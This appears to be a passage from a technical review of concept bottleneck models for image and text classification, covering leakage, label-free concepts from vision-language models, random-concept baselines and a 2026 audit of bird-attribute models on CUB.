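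|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 35.0 | 100.0 | 19.8 | 72.1 | 3.8 | 77.4 |
| CBM | 28.1 | 99.9 | 18.5 | 73.8 | 3.8 | 77.6 |
| CEM | 43.2 | 100.0 | 27.2 | 73.1 | 3.9 | 77.5 |
| Minimal CBM, weak penalty | 10.7 | 92.7 | 18.0 | 72.4 | 3.4 | 78.3 |
| Minimal CBM, medium penalty | 6.7 | 46.0 | 18.1 | 70.8 | 2.8 | 77.4 |
| Minimal CBM, strong penalty | 0.0 | 24.9 | 17.6 | 70.5 | 2.4 | 73.5 |

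The MPI3D result is the clearest evidence for their argument. Every model predicted the concepts perfectly, but the concepts contain little information about the shape. Two other CBM variants, which place a bottleneck after the concept layer, reached only 24.2% accuracy. About 75 percentage points of the ordinary CBM's accuracy therefore came from information that its concepts do not contain, and its concept accuracy did not reveal this.

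The evidence from photographs is weaker. On CIFAR-10, even the strong penalty removed little of the leakage. On CUB, the leakage figures vary by about a point between runs, so the differences are hard to distinguish from chance. There may also have been little information left to leak, since the true values of 12 attribute groups probably come close to identifying the species, and the species determines the remaining groups. The strong penalty still lowered accuracy on CUB by about 4 points.

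The CEM held more information about the withheld attributes than the black box did on MPI3D and CIFAR-10, but not on all five datasets. Parisini and colleagues also found that a CEM's representation of one concept leaks information about others, in addition to the class information it leaks by design.

Some of the extra information is irrelevant to the task. The shape in MPI3D does not depend on the arm's vertical position, yet the CBM removed 7.4% of the uncertainty about that position and the CEM removed 15.5%. The minimal CBM removed none at any setting. Almudévar and colleagues do not consider the minimal CBM's lower task accuracy a fault, because it means that predictions rely less on information outside the concepts. They also found that correcting many concepts could increase an ordinary CBM's error, while minimal CBMs with a weak or medium penalty generally responded best to corrections.

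### A penalty that can raise accuracy

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* reports that a different penalty usually improves accuracy. This penalty reduces I(X;C), here the total information that the predicted concepts contain about the picture, while the rest of the loss rewards information about the class. A leaked clue to the species can therefore remain in the predicted concepts if it helps the prediction enough. The minimal CBM's penalty, by contrast, applies to any information beyond the concept label.

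The table shows percentage accuracies without the penalty and with one of the paper's two versions of it. IntCEM is a later CEM trained to respond better to corrections, and aPY is a dataset of object photographs labeled with attributes.

| Model | CUB, without | CUB, with | AwA2, without | AwA2, with | aPY, without | aPY, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint CBM | 70.8 | 72.6 | 87.6 | 87.4 | 79.7 | 86.0 |
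| Independent CBM | 63.9 | 64.6 | 85.2 | 85.3 | 79.2 | 84.8 |
| IntCEM | 75.9 | 77.3 | 88.4 | 88.6 | 86.9 | 87.7 |
| Black box | 91.9 | – | 89.3 | – | 86.6 | – |

Accuracy rises by 0.7 to 1.8 points on CUB and by up to 6.3 points on aPY, where the joint CBM becomes almost as accurate as the black box. Accuracy barely changes on AwA2.

The penalty also reduced leakage, which the paper measures with an impurity score. The score rises when the representation of one concept reveals more about other concepts than that concept's true label would. On CUB, it fell from 4.7 to 2.0 for the joint CBM and from 8.7 to 6.1 for IntCEM. Even with the penalty, IntCEM, the embedding model, leaked more than the joint CBM did without it. When the experimenters removed the half of the concepts that best predicted the species, the scores without the penalty rose to 16.3 for the joint CBM and 20.9 for IntCEM, and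 the penalty lowered each by about 3 points.

Removing information probably did not cause the accuracy gains. In the paper's analysis, ordinary CBMs compressed the image more than the penalised versions did, and the paper suggests that the ordinary CBMs had discarded useful features. Raising the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 0.9 also made almost no difference to accuracy on CUB. Training time mattered far more. Increasing the number of passes through the data from 100 to 1,000 raised the joint CBM's accuracy from 70.8% to 79.5%, and the penalty then added another 1.5 points.

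### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga, the first author of the CEM paper, argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake when the concept list is incomplete, as most are, because few people will choose a much less accurate model. He argues that the aim should instead be "benign" leakage, which meets two conditions.

The first is sufficiency. Suppose each concept's representation has a part that a correction changes and a remainder, and call all the remainders together R. They should contain the class information that the concepts lack:

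I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C)

For the tanagers, R has to encode the wing colour or something equally useful. The second condition, localisation, requires the class information specific to a concept to be stored in the part that a correction changes. If the model also kept a copy of "crested head" in R, the final layer could continue to use the old value after a birdwatcher corrected the crest.

To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss for class errors that remain after every labelled concept has been corrected. The final layer then receives the true concepts and R, and the lowest loss it can reach is

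H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C)

where H is the remaining uncertainty about the class. The data fix the first term on the right, so lowering the loss means raising the second, which is the quantity in the sufficiency condition. This proof assumes that corrections already replace only the concept part. Localisation itself has no such proof. The paper's hypothesis is that networks favour simple solutions, and that using a corrected value where it appears is simpler than storing a second copy elsewhere.

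One experiment supports the hypothesis. During training, Espinosa Zarlenga overwrote 22 units of an ordinary network with true concept values but included no loss for predicting the concepts. The units still tracked their concepts, with an average AUC of 80.8%, and correcting them improved the network's accuracy. The extra loss also made several leaky models respond to corrections when they had barely responded before, including large hybrids and CEMs trained without RandInt.

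The main example is the hybrid with 22 labelled attributes and 500 unlabelled units. Espinosa Zarlenga compared its five largest weights for each species with those of an independently trained CBM, and on average 4.3 of the five were the same. Two independent CBMs trained from different random starting points shared 4.5, while a hybrid without the extra loss shared only 2.0 with the independent CBM. By this measure, the leaky hybrid uses the named attributes much as a model with little leakage does.

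The comparison leaves out the combined effect of the unlabelled units. Hundreds of small weights can together have more effect than five large ones, and even one small weight has a large effect if its unit takes large values. Switching the unlabelled units off, as in Debot and Marra's test, would show more directly how often they change the answer.

Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that a partial explanation is still useful, and that if the list of concepts is incomplete, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. The second claim seems too strong, because the concepts in such a model do account for why it answered "scarlet tanager", even if they may not explain why the bird is one. Someone who wants to check the model's reasoning needs that account, while someone who mainly wants accurate predictions that respond to corrections may reasonably prefer the leaky model.

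The paper accepts that leakage can raise safety concerns, such as reliance on misleading clues, but treats these as a problem of neural networks in general. It also acknowledges that leakage can make corrections much less effective when new data differ from the training data. In a CEM, for example, the vectors for "red breast" could encode information about the forest behind the bird, which would remain after the concept was corrected.

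## Concepts supplied by pretrained vision and language models

Both sides of the dispute over leakage assume that people have labelled at least some concepts. Since 2022, many researchers have used pretrained models instead of people to do the labelling. A language model proposes names for the concepts. For a northern cardinal, it might list a red crest, a black mask and a thick orange bill. A vision-language model such as CLIP then scores each picture against each name. CLIP has one encoder for pictures and one for text, trained so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors, and the score is the dot product of the two vectors. A sparse linear layer, with most of its weights at zero, predicts the class from the scores.

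A pretrained model can score photographs for "red crest" without anyone labelling crests in thousands of them, but nobody has checked that the score responds to crests. *CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026) found that CLIP's scores for "hair", "muzzle" and "tail" rise and fall together, so "tail" scores highly even in pictures that show only a cat's face.

### From a few labelled pictures to none

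In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) turned trained networks into CBMs without retraining them. For each concept, they took 50 pictures that showed it and 50 that didn't, often from another dataset, and trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups by the frozen backbone's features. A picture's score for the concept measures how far its features lie along the direction that separates the groups. If the backbone is CLIP's image encoder, the text vector for the concept's name can serve as that direction, so no example pictures are needed.

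On CIFAR-100, a linear probe on the backbone reached 70.1% accuracy. The post-hoc CBM reached 52.0% with 170 concepts from labelled pictures and 60.0% with 527 text concepts. Adding a side channel from the backbone to the classes raised these scores to 68.0% and 69.1%.

A model using eight clinical concepts distinguished malignant skin lesions from benign ones nearly as well as the original black-box model, with an AUC of 0.947 compared with 0.963. On a second set of lesions, it scored 0.736 compared with 0.821, although Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe it as matching the original there too.

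Language models removed the need for a ready-made concept list. *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3 to write descriptive sentences and CLIP to match them to pictures. Across 11 datasets, its models beat linear probes by 11.7% when given one training picture per class and performed comparably when given more.

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to backbones other than CLIP. They asked GPT-3 to list each class's important features, the things usually seen around it, and its broader categories. They then removed concepts that had long names, nearly duplicated another concept, were too similar to a class name, or were barely detected by CLIP in the training images. They trained a linear layer to turn the backbone's features into concept scores similar to CLIP's, and dropped any concept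 whose scores the layer could not reproduce well. The final layer has 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

The table gives percentage accuracies for models with the same backbone. The "sparse black box" has the same limit on its final weights but no concept layer. Places365 contains photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

| Dataset | Concepts | Black box | Sparse black box | Label-free CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
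| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 88.8 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 824 | 70.1 | 58.3 | 65.1 |
| CUB | 211 | 76.7 | 76.0 | 74.3 |
| Places365 | 2,202 | 48.6 | 38.5 | 43.7 |
| ImageNet | 4,505 | 76.1 | 74.4 | 72.0 |

The label-free CBM is 2.4 to 5.0 points less accurate than the black box. On CUB and ImageNet, it is also about 2 points less accurate than the sparse black box, so using concepts lowers accuracy beyond the loss from sparsity. On the other three datasets, it is more accurate than the sparse black box, probably because each concept score combines many backbone features, so 30 concepts can carry more information than 30 raw features.

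Oikarinen and colleagues also report a large lead over the post-hoc CBM on CUB, 74.3% to 59.6%, but the lead comes from the backbones. Both papers describe their black box as a ResNet-18 trained on CUB from the same code library, yet the two black boxes differ in accuracy by about as much as the CBMs do. The post-hoc paper reports 61.2% for its black box and 58.8% for its CBM, a loss of 2.4 points. The CBM from Oikarinen and colleagues loses the same amount relative to its own black box.

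### Why random words can work as concepts

Suppose a backbone produces two features, z₁ = 3 and z₂ = 1, and the black box computes the score for "cardinal" as 2z₁ − z₂ = 5. Two meaningless concepts can be defined as a = z₁ + z₂ = 4 and b = z₁ − z₂ = 2. A final layer that computes 0.5a + 1.5b also gets 5, and the two formulas agree for every picture. The concepts could be given any names, such as "crest" and "bill", without changing a prediction.

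The same can happen in a label-free CBM, because its concept layer and its final layer are both linear. Two consecutive linear layers are equivalent to one, which could have been fitted directly to the backbone. Tapli and colleagues call this the linearity problem. They demonstrated it on ImageNet100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, by replacing the concept list first with random strings of letters and then with words from Wikipedia's article on Roman law. The linear CBM still classified more than 85% of the pictures correctly.

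The number of concepts determines how much of the backbone's information reaches the final layer. *VLG-CBM* (2024) proves that when a final layer is trained to approximate a linear classifier through random concepts, its expected squared error falls linearly as concepts are added, reaching zero once there are as many concepts as backbone features. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so the 4,505 concepts of the label-free ImageNet model are enough to preserve all of them. The model's 4-point loss probably comes mostly from the limit on its final weights, which prevents the final layer from fully recovering the features from the concepts.

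Fewer concepts may also be enough. When features vary along only m independent directions, m random concepts almost always allow a final layer to reconstruct the features exactly and copy the black box (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026, *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*).

Experiments agree with the theory. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) tested classifiers that told odd handwritten digits from even ones, where each concept was which side of a random boundary the digit fell on. As the number of concepts grew, accuracy approached that of a model with all the features. Graded concept scores always gave higher accuracy than rounded ones, but accuracy rose with more concepts in both cases. Schmalwasser and colleagues repeated the test with random directions in the feature spaces of four datasets, including CUB and CIFAR-100,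 and accuracy again approached that of the black-box model. Post-hoc and label-free CBMs with real concepts were only marginally more accurate than models using the same number of random directions.

Using very few concepts can limit accuracy. Kazmierczak and colleagues merged 226 bird concepts into eight groups and predicted the species from the eight group scores. Their method reached 34.2% accuracy on CUB, and the best competing method, also limited to eight values, reached 35.8%.

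### A black-box teacher for the final layer

Tapli and colleagues tried to make accuracy depend on the concepts again, then to win back what this cost. Their method has four steps:

1. A vision-language model scores every training picture against every concept.
2. A small network learns to predict those scores from the backbone's features. It has two linear layers with a ReLU between them, which sets negative values to zero and so prevents the layers from collapsing into one.
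3. A linear probe, fitted to the same backbone, becomes the teacher.
4. The final linear layer learns to predict the class from the predicted concept scores, using both the true labels and the teacher's output.

The last step minimises

α × (label loss + sparsity penalty) + β × distillation loss

where the distillation loss measures how far the model's class probabilities are from the teacher's. If the teacher gives a photograph a 70% chance of being a cardinal and 25% of being a summer tanager, the final layer learns that the two species look alike as well as which answer is right. The concept scores are already fixed by then, so the teacher affects only how the final layer uses them.

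On ImageNet100 with a ResNet-50, the probe reached 91.3% accuracy and a linear CBM 88.0%. Adding the ReLU lowered the CBM's accuracy to 82.3%, and adding the teacher then raised it to 85.6%. The teacher helped less on Places365, where it raised the CBM's accuracy from 33.6% to 35.4%, still 12 points below the probe.

With random words, the version with the ReLU and the teacher lost about 25 points on ImageNet100. That is a real improvement on the linear CBM, whose accuracy hardly changed. But accuracy was still roughly 60%, compared with 1% for guessing, so meaningless strings still carry a lot of information about the class. This is presumably because the vision-language model's score for a random string also varies with what the picture shows.

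The next table separates the backbone's effect from the bottleneck's. It gives percentage accuracies on ImageNet100, whose concept list has 4,751 entries. The vision-language models CLIP, SAIL, FLAIR and SigLIP supplied the concept scores.

| Backbone | Linear probe | CBM, CLIP | CBM, SAIL | CBM, FLAIR | CBM, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.3 | 89.2 | 85.6 | 87.0 | 90.1 |
| DINOv2 | 92.7 | 92.2 | 89.3 | 89.7 | 91.7 |
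| Franca | 94.1 | 93.7 | 88.4 | 90.1 | 93.7 |
| Perception Encoder | 96.6 | 95.8 | 93.6 | 93.8 | 96.1 |

Replacing the ResNet-50 with the Perception Encoder raises the accuracy of every CBM by 6 to 8 points and that of the probe by 5. The gap between a CBM and its probe depends more on the vision-language model. It averages 0.8 points with SigLIP, 1.0 with CLIP, 3.5 with FLAIR and 4.5 with SAIL.

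A small accuracy gap between a CBM and its probe is not necessarily a good sign. Tapli and colleagues measure a concept list's relevance by the entropy of each picture's 100 highest scores, which is low when a few concepts stand out and at most 4.61. With SAIL, the relevant concepts for ImageNet100 had an entropy of 3.66 and the Roman law words 4.50. With CLIP, both lists had an entropy of 4.48, and on CUB the Roman law words had slightly lower entropy than the real bird attributes. SAIL was the only one of the four models to separate the lists clearly, and it also had the largest gap. The random-word test used only SAIL, so it does not show whether the CBMs within a point of their probes rely on what their concepts mean.

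The paper compares its new model with older CBMs that use different backbones. On CIFAR-100, the new model reached 92.5% accuracy with the Perception Encoder, while the label-free CBM reached 65.1%. The label-free CBM's black-box counterpart reached only 70.1%, so a CBM that matched it would still have scored 22 points below the new model.

### Choosing concepts where the model and its teacher disagree

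Stammer and colleagues' AnyBottle starts from unnamed concepts and keeps only the ones it needs. The candidates come from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to convert a list of features into a much longer list, with few non-zero entries, from which it can reconstruct the original. Each entry in the longer list tends to respond to one recurring pattern, such as a toothed chain, and serves as a candidate concept. AnyBottle's autoencoder turns the 512 features of each image patch into 8,192 entries, of which 12 are active at a time. The autoencoder is first trained on a general image collection, then adapted to the task with further training.

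The teacher is a small neural network trained on the same frozen backbone. Suppose AnyBottle has selected "red breast" and "crested head". The teacher can distinguish summer tanagers from scarlet tanagers and the bottleneck can't, so their predictions differ most on photographs of tanagers. In those photographs, the teacher relies on patches showing the wings, which the bottleneck doesn't use. The autoencoder's concepts that respond to those patches become candidates, and the algorithm adds the one that best accounts for the difference in predictions, ideally "black wings".

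To find it, the algorithm fits the teacher's outputs as closely as possible with a weighted sum of the selected concepts. R is the part left over. Candidate j gets the score

‖cⱼᵀR‖ / ‖cⱼ‖

where cⱼ lists its activation in every training picture. The score is high when the candidate is active in the pictures where R is large and consistent in direction. After each addition, the algorithm retrains the bottleneck and looks for new disagreements, until it has nearly caught up with the teacher or stops improving.

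A final round of training keeps only the first few concepts at each step, with the number chosen at random, so that the model can classify an image using any number of them. At test time it can stop adding concepts once its confidence is high enough. It needed two concepts to pass 90% confidence on a picture of a gorilla and 14 to reach 95% on a picture of a polar bear.

The table gives the difference in balanced accuracy between AnyBottle and its teacher, averaged over three runs. All the datasets except the flowers and skin lesions are subsets of ImageNet.

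| Dataset | Classes | Concepts | Gap to teacher, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 10 | 34 | +0.3 |
| Dog breeds | 10 | 37 | −1.8 |
| Machines | 15 | 110 | +0.3 |
| Animals and machines | 20 | 76 | −0.3 |
| Flowers | 102 | 166 | +1.1 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 447 | −2.2 |

The gaps are small, but on most of these tasks careful concept selection does little to narrow them and mainly makes the model easier to read. When Stammer and colleagues chose concepts from the pool at random, the average gap on the first five datasets hardly changed. Random selection needed more concepts, for example 185 instead of 34 on Imagenette, and the pictures that activated each concept had less in common. It lowered accuracy much only on skin lesions, where the gap was 11.7 points.

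The pool itself matters more on unfamiliar pictures. Without the extra training on skin lesions, AnyBottle fell 12.4 points short of its teacher.

An automated agent names the selected concepts by testing how each responds to altered pictures. It called one concept a fuel nozzle, although several of the pictures that activated it more plausibly showed a chainsaw handle. A person can catch such errors more easily among 34 concepts than among 8,192. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) also takes its concepts from a sparse autoencoder, but language models name them first and then discard any that are hard to see, describe the background or don't help to separate the classes. AnyBottle has no such filter, so if its teacher recognises boats by the water around them, AnyBottle will look for a concept that does the same.

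### Testing the scores against known concepts

If random directions can classify pictures, task accuracy can't show whether a concept score measures the concept it is named after. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this directly in June 2026 on Elements, a synthetic dataset of objects with known shape, colour and texture. The task was to sort pictures of single objects, such as a red striped square, into 36 classes.

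The researchers trained the concept layer in different ways and applied two classifiers to its scores. One learned from the scores, as in an ordinary post-hoc CBM. The other, the oracle, used the correct rule for assigning classes from true concepts, so it could succeed only if the scores represented the intended concepts. All figures are percentages.

| How the concept layer was trained | Concept accuracy | Learned classifier | Oracle |
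|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, pictures from the task | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| True labels, several objects that all have the concept | 70 | 100 | 99 |
| True labels, several objects of which at least one has it | 89 | 100 | 85 |
| True labels, visually different pictures | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| Labels from CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| Labels from DINOv3 | 58 | 100 | 78 |
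| Labels from Grounding DINO | 85 | 100 | 4 |

The learned classifier is almost perfect in every row, even where the oracle does little better than the 3% expected by chance. Grounding DINO, an object detector, reaches 85% concept accuracy, but its oracle is nearly useless. The detector often missed the shapes and textures entirely, which still gives high concept accuracy because "absent" is usually the right answer.

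Random labelling errors did little harm because they average out during training, but systematic errors do not. If a vision-language model reports a boat in every image that contains water, the concept layer learns to treat water as evidence of a boat. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that imperfect labels still produce the right concept layer if their errors are uncorrelated with the backbone's features. But this correlation alone is a poor basis for choosing a labelling model. Grounding DINO had the lowest correlation and is therefore ranked first in the paper, even though it had by far the worst oracle result.

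Their check for borrowed concept pictures looks more useful. They train a classifier on the backbone's features to tell the borrowed pictures from the task's own. The more easily it separates them, the less the concepts should be trusted on the new task. On Elements, this measure correlated above 0.9 with the actual increase in concept error. It needs no concept labels for the task.

The oracle is a strict test, since it also fails if a score tracks the right property on the wrong scale. Plain shapes on a white background are unlike the photographs that vision-language models learn from, so the same models would probably label ordinary photographs better. Even so, the experiment shows that a classifier can be 100% accurate using badly wrong concept scores.

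### Concept bottlenecks for text

The same approach works for text, with a sentence-embedding model in place of CLIP. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025), Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues asked ChatGPT for concepts for each class. They then scored each text on each concept by how similar their embeddings were. This avoided asking a language model about every concept in every text, which would have taken about 267 million queries for their largest dataset. Finally, they trained RoBERTa to predict the concept scores and added a sparse linear layer to predict the class.

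Before training, they also corrected the scores. ChatGPT had proposed each concept for one class, and they set that concept's score to zero in every text from another class. The table shows percentage accuracies with and without this correction, next to those of an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa. The first two tasks classify reviews as positive or negative, and the others sort texts by topic.

| Dataset | Concepts | Black box | CBM, uncorrected | CBM, corrected |
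|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 208 | 94.6 | 90.1 | 94.1 |
| Yelp | 248 | 97.8 | 93.1 | 98.1 |
| AG News | 216 | 95.1 | 90.1 | 94.5 |
| DBpedia | 476 | 99.2 | 98.3 | 99.3 |

With the correction, the CBM stays within 0.6 points of the black box and slightly beats it twice. But the correction puts information about the class label into the concept labels. If "convincing acting" is on the list for positive reviews, a negative review that praises the acting gets a zero for it, and the concept comes closer to meaning "positive review that mentions acting". The gap without the correction, 0.9 to 5.0 points, is probably a better estimate of how much accuracy the bottleneck loses. The paper's human raters judged each concept by the texts that activated it most strongly, which would seldom expose this problem.

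AnyBottle needs only 94 concepts on AG News to stay within 0.2 points of its teacher. Its accuracy of 90.4% is 4 points below the corrected CBM's, but its teacher, which uses a frozen language model, is also about 4 points below the fine-tuned RoBERTa. Stammer and colleagues also tried a poor teacher, a small language model that had to name the role of a sentence from a medical abstract in one word and was right only 27.9% of the time. AnyBottle reached 43.8%, but a linear probe on the whole concept pool reached 70.9%, so following a teacher can evidently limit a bottleneck's accuracy.

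### No SENN to compare with

The main accuracy comparisons in the post-hoc, label-free, teacher-guided, AnyBottle and text papers don't include a SENN, and neither does the faithfulness study. They therefore can't show whether classifiers are more accurate with concepts from pretrained models than with concepts a SENN learns itself.

Scores from separate papers are a poor basis for comparing SENNs with label-free CBMs. On CUB, Wang and colleagues' SENN scored 8.9 points below its black-box counterpart, and the label-free CBM scored 2.4 points below its counterpart. But the label-free CBM started from a backbone already trained to recognise the 200 species in CUB, and Wang and colleagues ran the SENN as a baseline for a rival method.

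A fair comparison would give both designs the same frozen features, which is feasible because Sawada and Nakamura's modified SENN already works from backbone features. Each design would also need a control for the meaning of its concepts. For the CBM, this could be a list of random words. For the SENN, it could be shuffling the concept values, as Parekh and colleagues did.

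## A 2026 audit of where accuracy on bird images comes from

Most results on the CUB bird photographs show how often a model names the right species, but not whether it used the named attributes to do so. In 2026, Saralajew and colleagues published an audit of two such models, a jointly trained CBM and a concept embedding model (CEM). They checked whether the final layer used information that the concept scores do not contain, and whether the scores rested on the wrong evidence, such as a "red wing" score computed from the bird's head.

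### Two sets of labels for the same birds

Most CBMs train on CUB's per-species labels, which are the same for every image of a given species. These agree with the per-image labels on about 82% of image–concept pairs. Keeping only the per-image labels that workers marked as certain, a little over half of them, raises agreement to only 84%. In nearly two-thirds of the disagreements, the worker saw an attribute that the species label lists as absent. In the rest, the species label lists as present an attribute that the worker did not mark, typically because the photograph does not show that part of the bird.

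Agreement of 82% is also less impressive than it sounds, because most birds lack most of the attributes. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) found almost the same overall agreement, 82.5%. But for 17 attributes, when a species was labelled as having the attribute, workers had marked it in only 57.5% of cases. One CBM in the paper's tests seems to have predicted "absent" almost every time, and it still matched 79.4% of the species labels.

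A model that recognises a cardinal from its general appearance can fill in all 112 attributes correctly without examining the beak or the wings. The attributes also identify the species, because no two species have the same 112 values. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) corrected every concept in a CBM trained on per-species labels, and the model then named 99.8% of the birds correctly. Saralajew and colleagues rounded the CEM's concept scores to 0 or 1 and picked the species whose profile differed in the fewest attributes, which gave the right answer for 70.5% of the test photographs.

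They argue that concept accuracy far above 82% can only come from predicting what is typical of a species, whether or not the photograph shows it. Their CBM and CEM both reach about 95%. The argument is persuasive, but 82% is not a firm limit, because some of the disagreements are workers' mistakes and a model might make fewer. Models trained only on per-image labels matched the per-species labels 84% of the time but the per-image labels only 80% of the time. The models either averaged out the workers' errors or recognised the species.

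Bader and colleagues tested this more directly with 38,400 realistic generated pictures of birds, each with one attribute changed so that it no longer matched the species, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. People picked out the new attribute 94.0% of the time. The CEM detected it in 45.7% of the pictures, an independently trained CBM in 40.8% and a joint CBM in 34.3%. Both CBMs still reported the old attribute nearly half the time, and in the blue jay example the CBM listed exactly the attributes of an ordinary blue jay. Generated pictures may confuse a model in other ways, but these results are consistent with a model that recognises the species first. Training on per-image labels made the CBMs less likely to report the old attribute, but they detected the new one even less often.

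### How far the true concepts go

To estimate how accurately birds can be classified from the annotated attributes, Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the true per-image labels, without photographs. They left out the per-species labels because a classifier could use them to look up the species. They tried logistic regression, a small neural network and boosted decision trees. The neural network did best, identifying 37.5% of the birds correctly, about half of what the CBM and CEM achieve with per-species labels.

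The audit describes this figure as the centre of a reference band rather than a ceiling. Each label is one worker's yes-or-no answer, so it can be wrong, and it cannot record that one breast is a deeper red than another. A model that takes the photograph as input can legitimately pick up details that the labels get wrong or leave out. The training set also has only about 24 photographs per species, and a classifier trained on more could probably cope better with the noise. An accuracy of 70% therefore doesn't prove that a model ignores its concepts, but it does need an explanation.

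### What the displayed scores contain

The audit checks for the first problem, information that bypasses the concept scores, with linear probes that predict the species from a trained model's scores alone. If the model is much more accurate than the probe, it is probably using information beyond those scores. The table gives species accuracy in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

| Training labels | Model | Model's own prediction | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores | Probe on embeddings |
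|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per species | CEM | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 | 75.0 |
| Per species | CBM | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 | – |
| Per image | CEM | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 | 68.6 |
| Per image | CBM | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 | – |

The CEM loses 7.2 points of accuracy with per-species labels and 15.3 with per-image labels when a probe can use only its concept scores. A probe on its embeddings recovers most or all of that loss, so the missing information is in the embeddings, which users never see.

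The CBM's gaps of 3.6 and 1.0 points are harder to interpret. Its final layer was trained together with the rest of the network, whereas the probe was trained afterwards, and Saralajew and colleagues concede that this difference may explain part of the gap. It may well explain nearly all of it, since a CBM's final layer receives only the concept scores. If so, the same difference could explain a few points of the CEM's gap.

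Rounding the scores, a common remedy for leakage, barely changes the result with per-species labels, because the rounded attributes still identify the species. With per-image labels, the CEM's probe loses 13.5 points after rounding and the CBM's loses 5.1, which suggests that the unrounded scores contained a good deal of extra information.

### Shrinking what each concept can see

The second problem can occur without a bypass, because the concept scores can absorb information about the species. The audit lists four ways this can happen. First, each feature in an ordinary network can draw on most of the photograph. Second, all the concepts usually share one list of features. Third, a score can rise because the features are large overall rather than because they match the concept. Fourth, joint training rewards any score that helps identify the species.

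To vary these conditions, the researchers built a model that compares each concept with every location in the photograph. At location (u, v), it computes features zᵢ(u, v) for concept i and measures how closely their direction matches a learned vector pᵢ:

sᵢ = max over (u, v) of cos(zᵢ(u, v), pᵢ)

A concept's score is its highest cosine similarity to the features at any location in the image. Cosine similarity ignores the size of the features, which blocks the third route. A probe then predicts the species from these scores alone, so no information can bypass them.

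The audit replaced the ResNet-50 backbone with BagNets, which limit each feature to one small square of the image. A square of 33 × 33 pixels covers about 2% of a 224 × 224 photograph. All the models in the table were trained on per-species labels.

| What a feature can see | Features for each concept | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the photograph | Separate | Concepts only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
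| 33 × 33 pixels | Separate | Concepts only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | Separate | Concepts only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | Separate | Concepts only | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | Separate | Joint | 70.6% | 55.0% |
| Most of the photograph | Shared | Concepts only | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | Shared | Concepts only | 77.2% | 20.6% |

Saralajew and colleagues seem to overstate their result when they conclude that most of the species information in the ResNet-50's scores comes from outside a local patch. Accuracy drops from 72% to 43%, a loss of less than half, and part of that loss comes from errors in detecting attributes. Small patches miss shapes, and patterns that spread over several parts of the bird, so the model gets about 11 attributes wrong per photograph instead of 5. Such errors alone can greatly reduce accuracy when a model looks up species by their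 attributes. When Park and colleagues flipped 20% of the training labels at random in a CBM that could see the whole photograph, concept accuracy fell from 96.5% to 91.6% and species accuracy from 74.3% to 50.4%. The set-ups differ, but the two declines are similar enough to suggest that poorer detection explains much of the BagNet result.

The audit also points out that 43% is close to the 37.5% that the true annotations support, but this comparison mixes the two kinds of label. With per-image labels, the same BagNet model reached only 25.2%.

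The result is clearer for joint training, which trades accuracy on the concepts for accuracy on the species. It raises the species information in the scores from 43% to 55%, while concept accuracy falls by 20 points, to less than a model would probably get by always answering "absent". Some of that fall may come from where the cut-off between "present" and "absent" lies, because the scores still rank birds with an attribute above birds without it 72% of the time, though this is down from 83%.

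Sharing features between concepts made both figures worse, especially with small patches. This is probably a side effect of the cosine score. If a patch shows a wing that is both black and striped, a shared vector cannot point towards both "black wing" and "striped wing" unless the two concept vectors are nearly the same.

The evidence about feature size comes from a separate test on an ordinary CBM, in which the size of the features and weights explained 99.7% of the variation in concept scores. Removing the influence of size cut species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4% but hardly changed concept accuracy. The shared ResNet-50 model in the table does not use size either and still reaches 64.7%, so the drop may be specific to that test.

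### Heads that stand in for wings and tails

The researchers could trace each of the 33-pixel model's concept scores to the exact patch that produced it and check whether the patch was on the right part of the bird. CUB includes the positions of 15 body parts, but the model was not trained on these positions. The table gives the share of scores whose patch was centred within about 34 pixels of the right part, counting only attributes that the model correctly predicted as present on a visible part.

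| Part of the bird | Per-species labels | Per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

A model trained on per-species labels mostly relies on the head, even for attributes of the wings or tail. The head is often the best clue to the species, and the species determines every label, so the head predicts "black tail" as well as the tail does. Per-image labels weaken this shortcut because they vary within a species. A stricter test used pairs of concepts, such as a black wing and a black crown, and measured how often the patch for each concept was nearer to its own part than to the other. This happened in 52% of cases with per-species labels and 57% with per-image labels, both close to the 50% expected by chance.

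*On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) had already reported a similar result for ordinary CBMs. Across eight backbones, the peak of a concept's heat map fell on the correct part only 11.7% to 26.2% of the time. Heat maps only approximate what a network uses, so the exact patches in the newer audit are stronger evidence.

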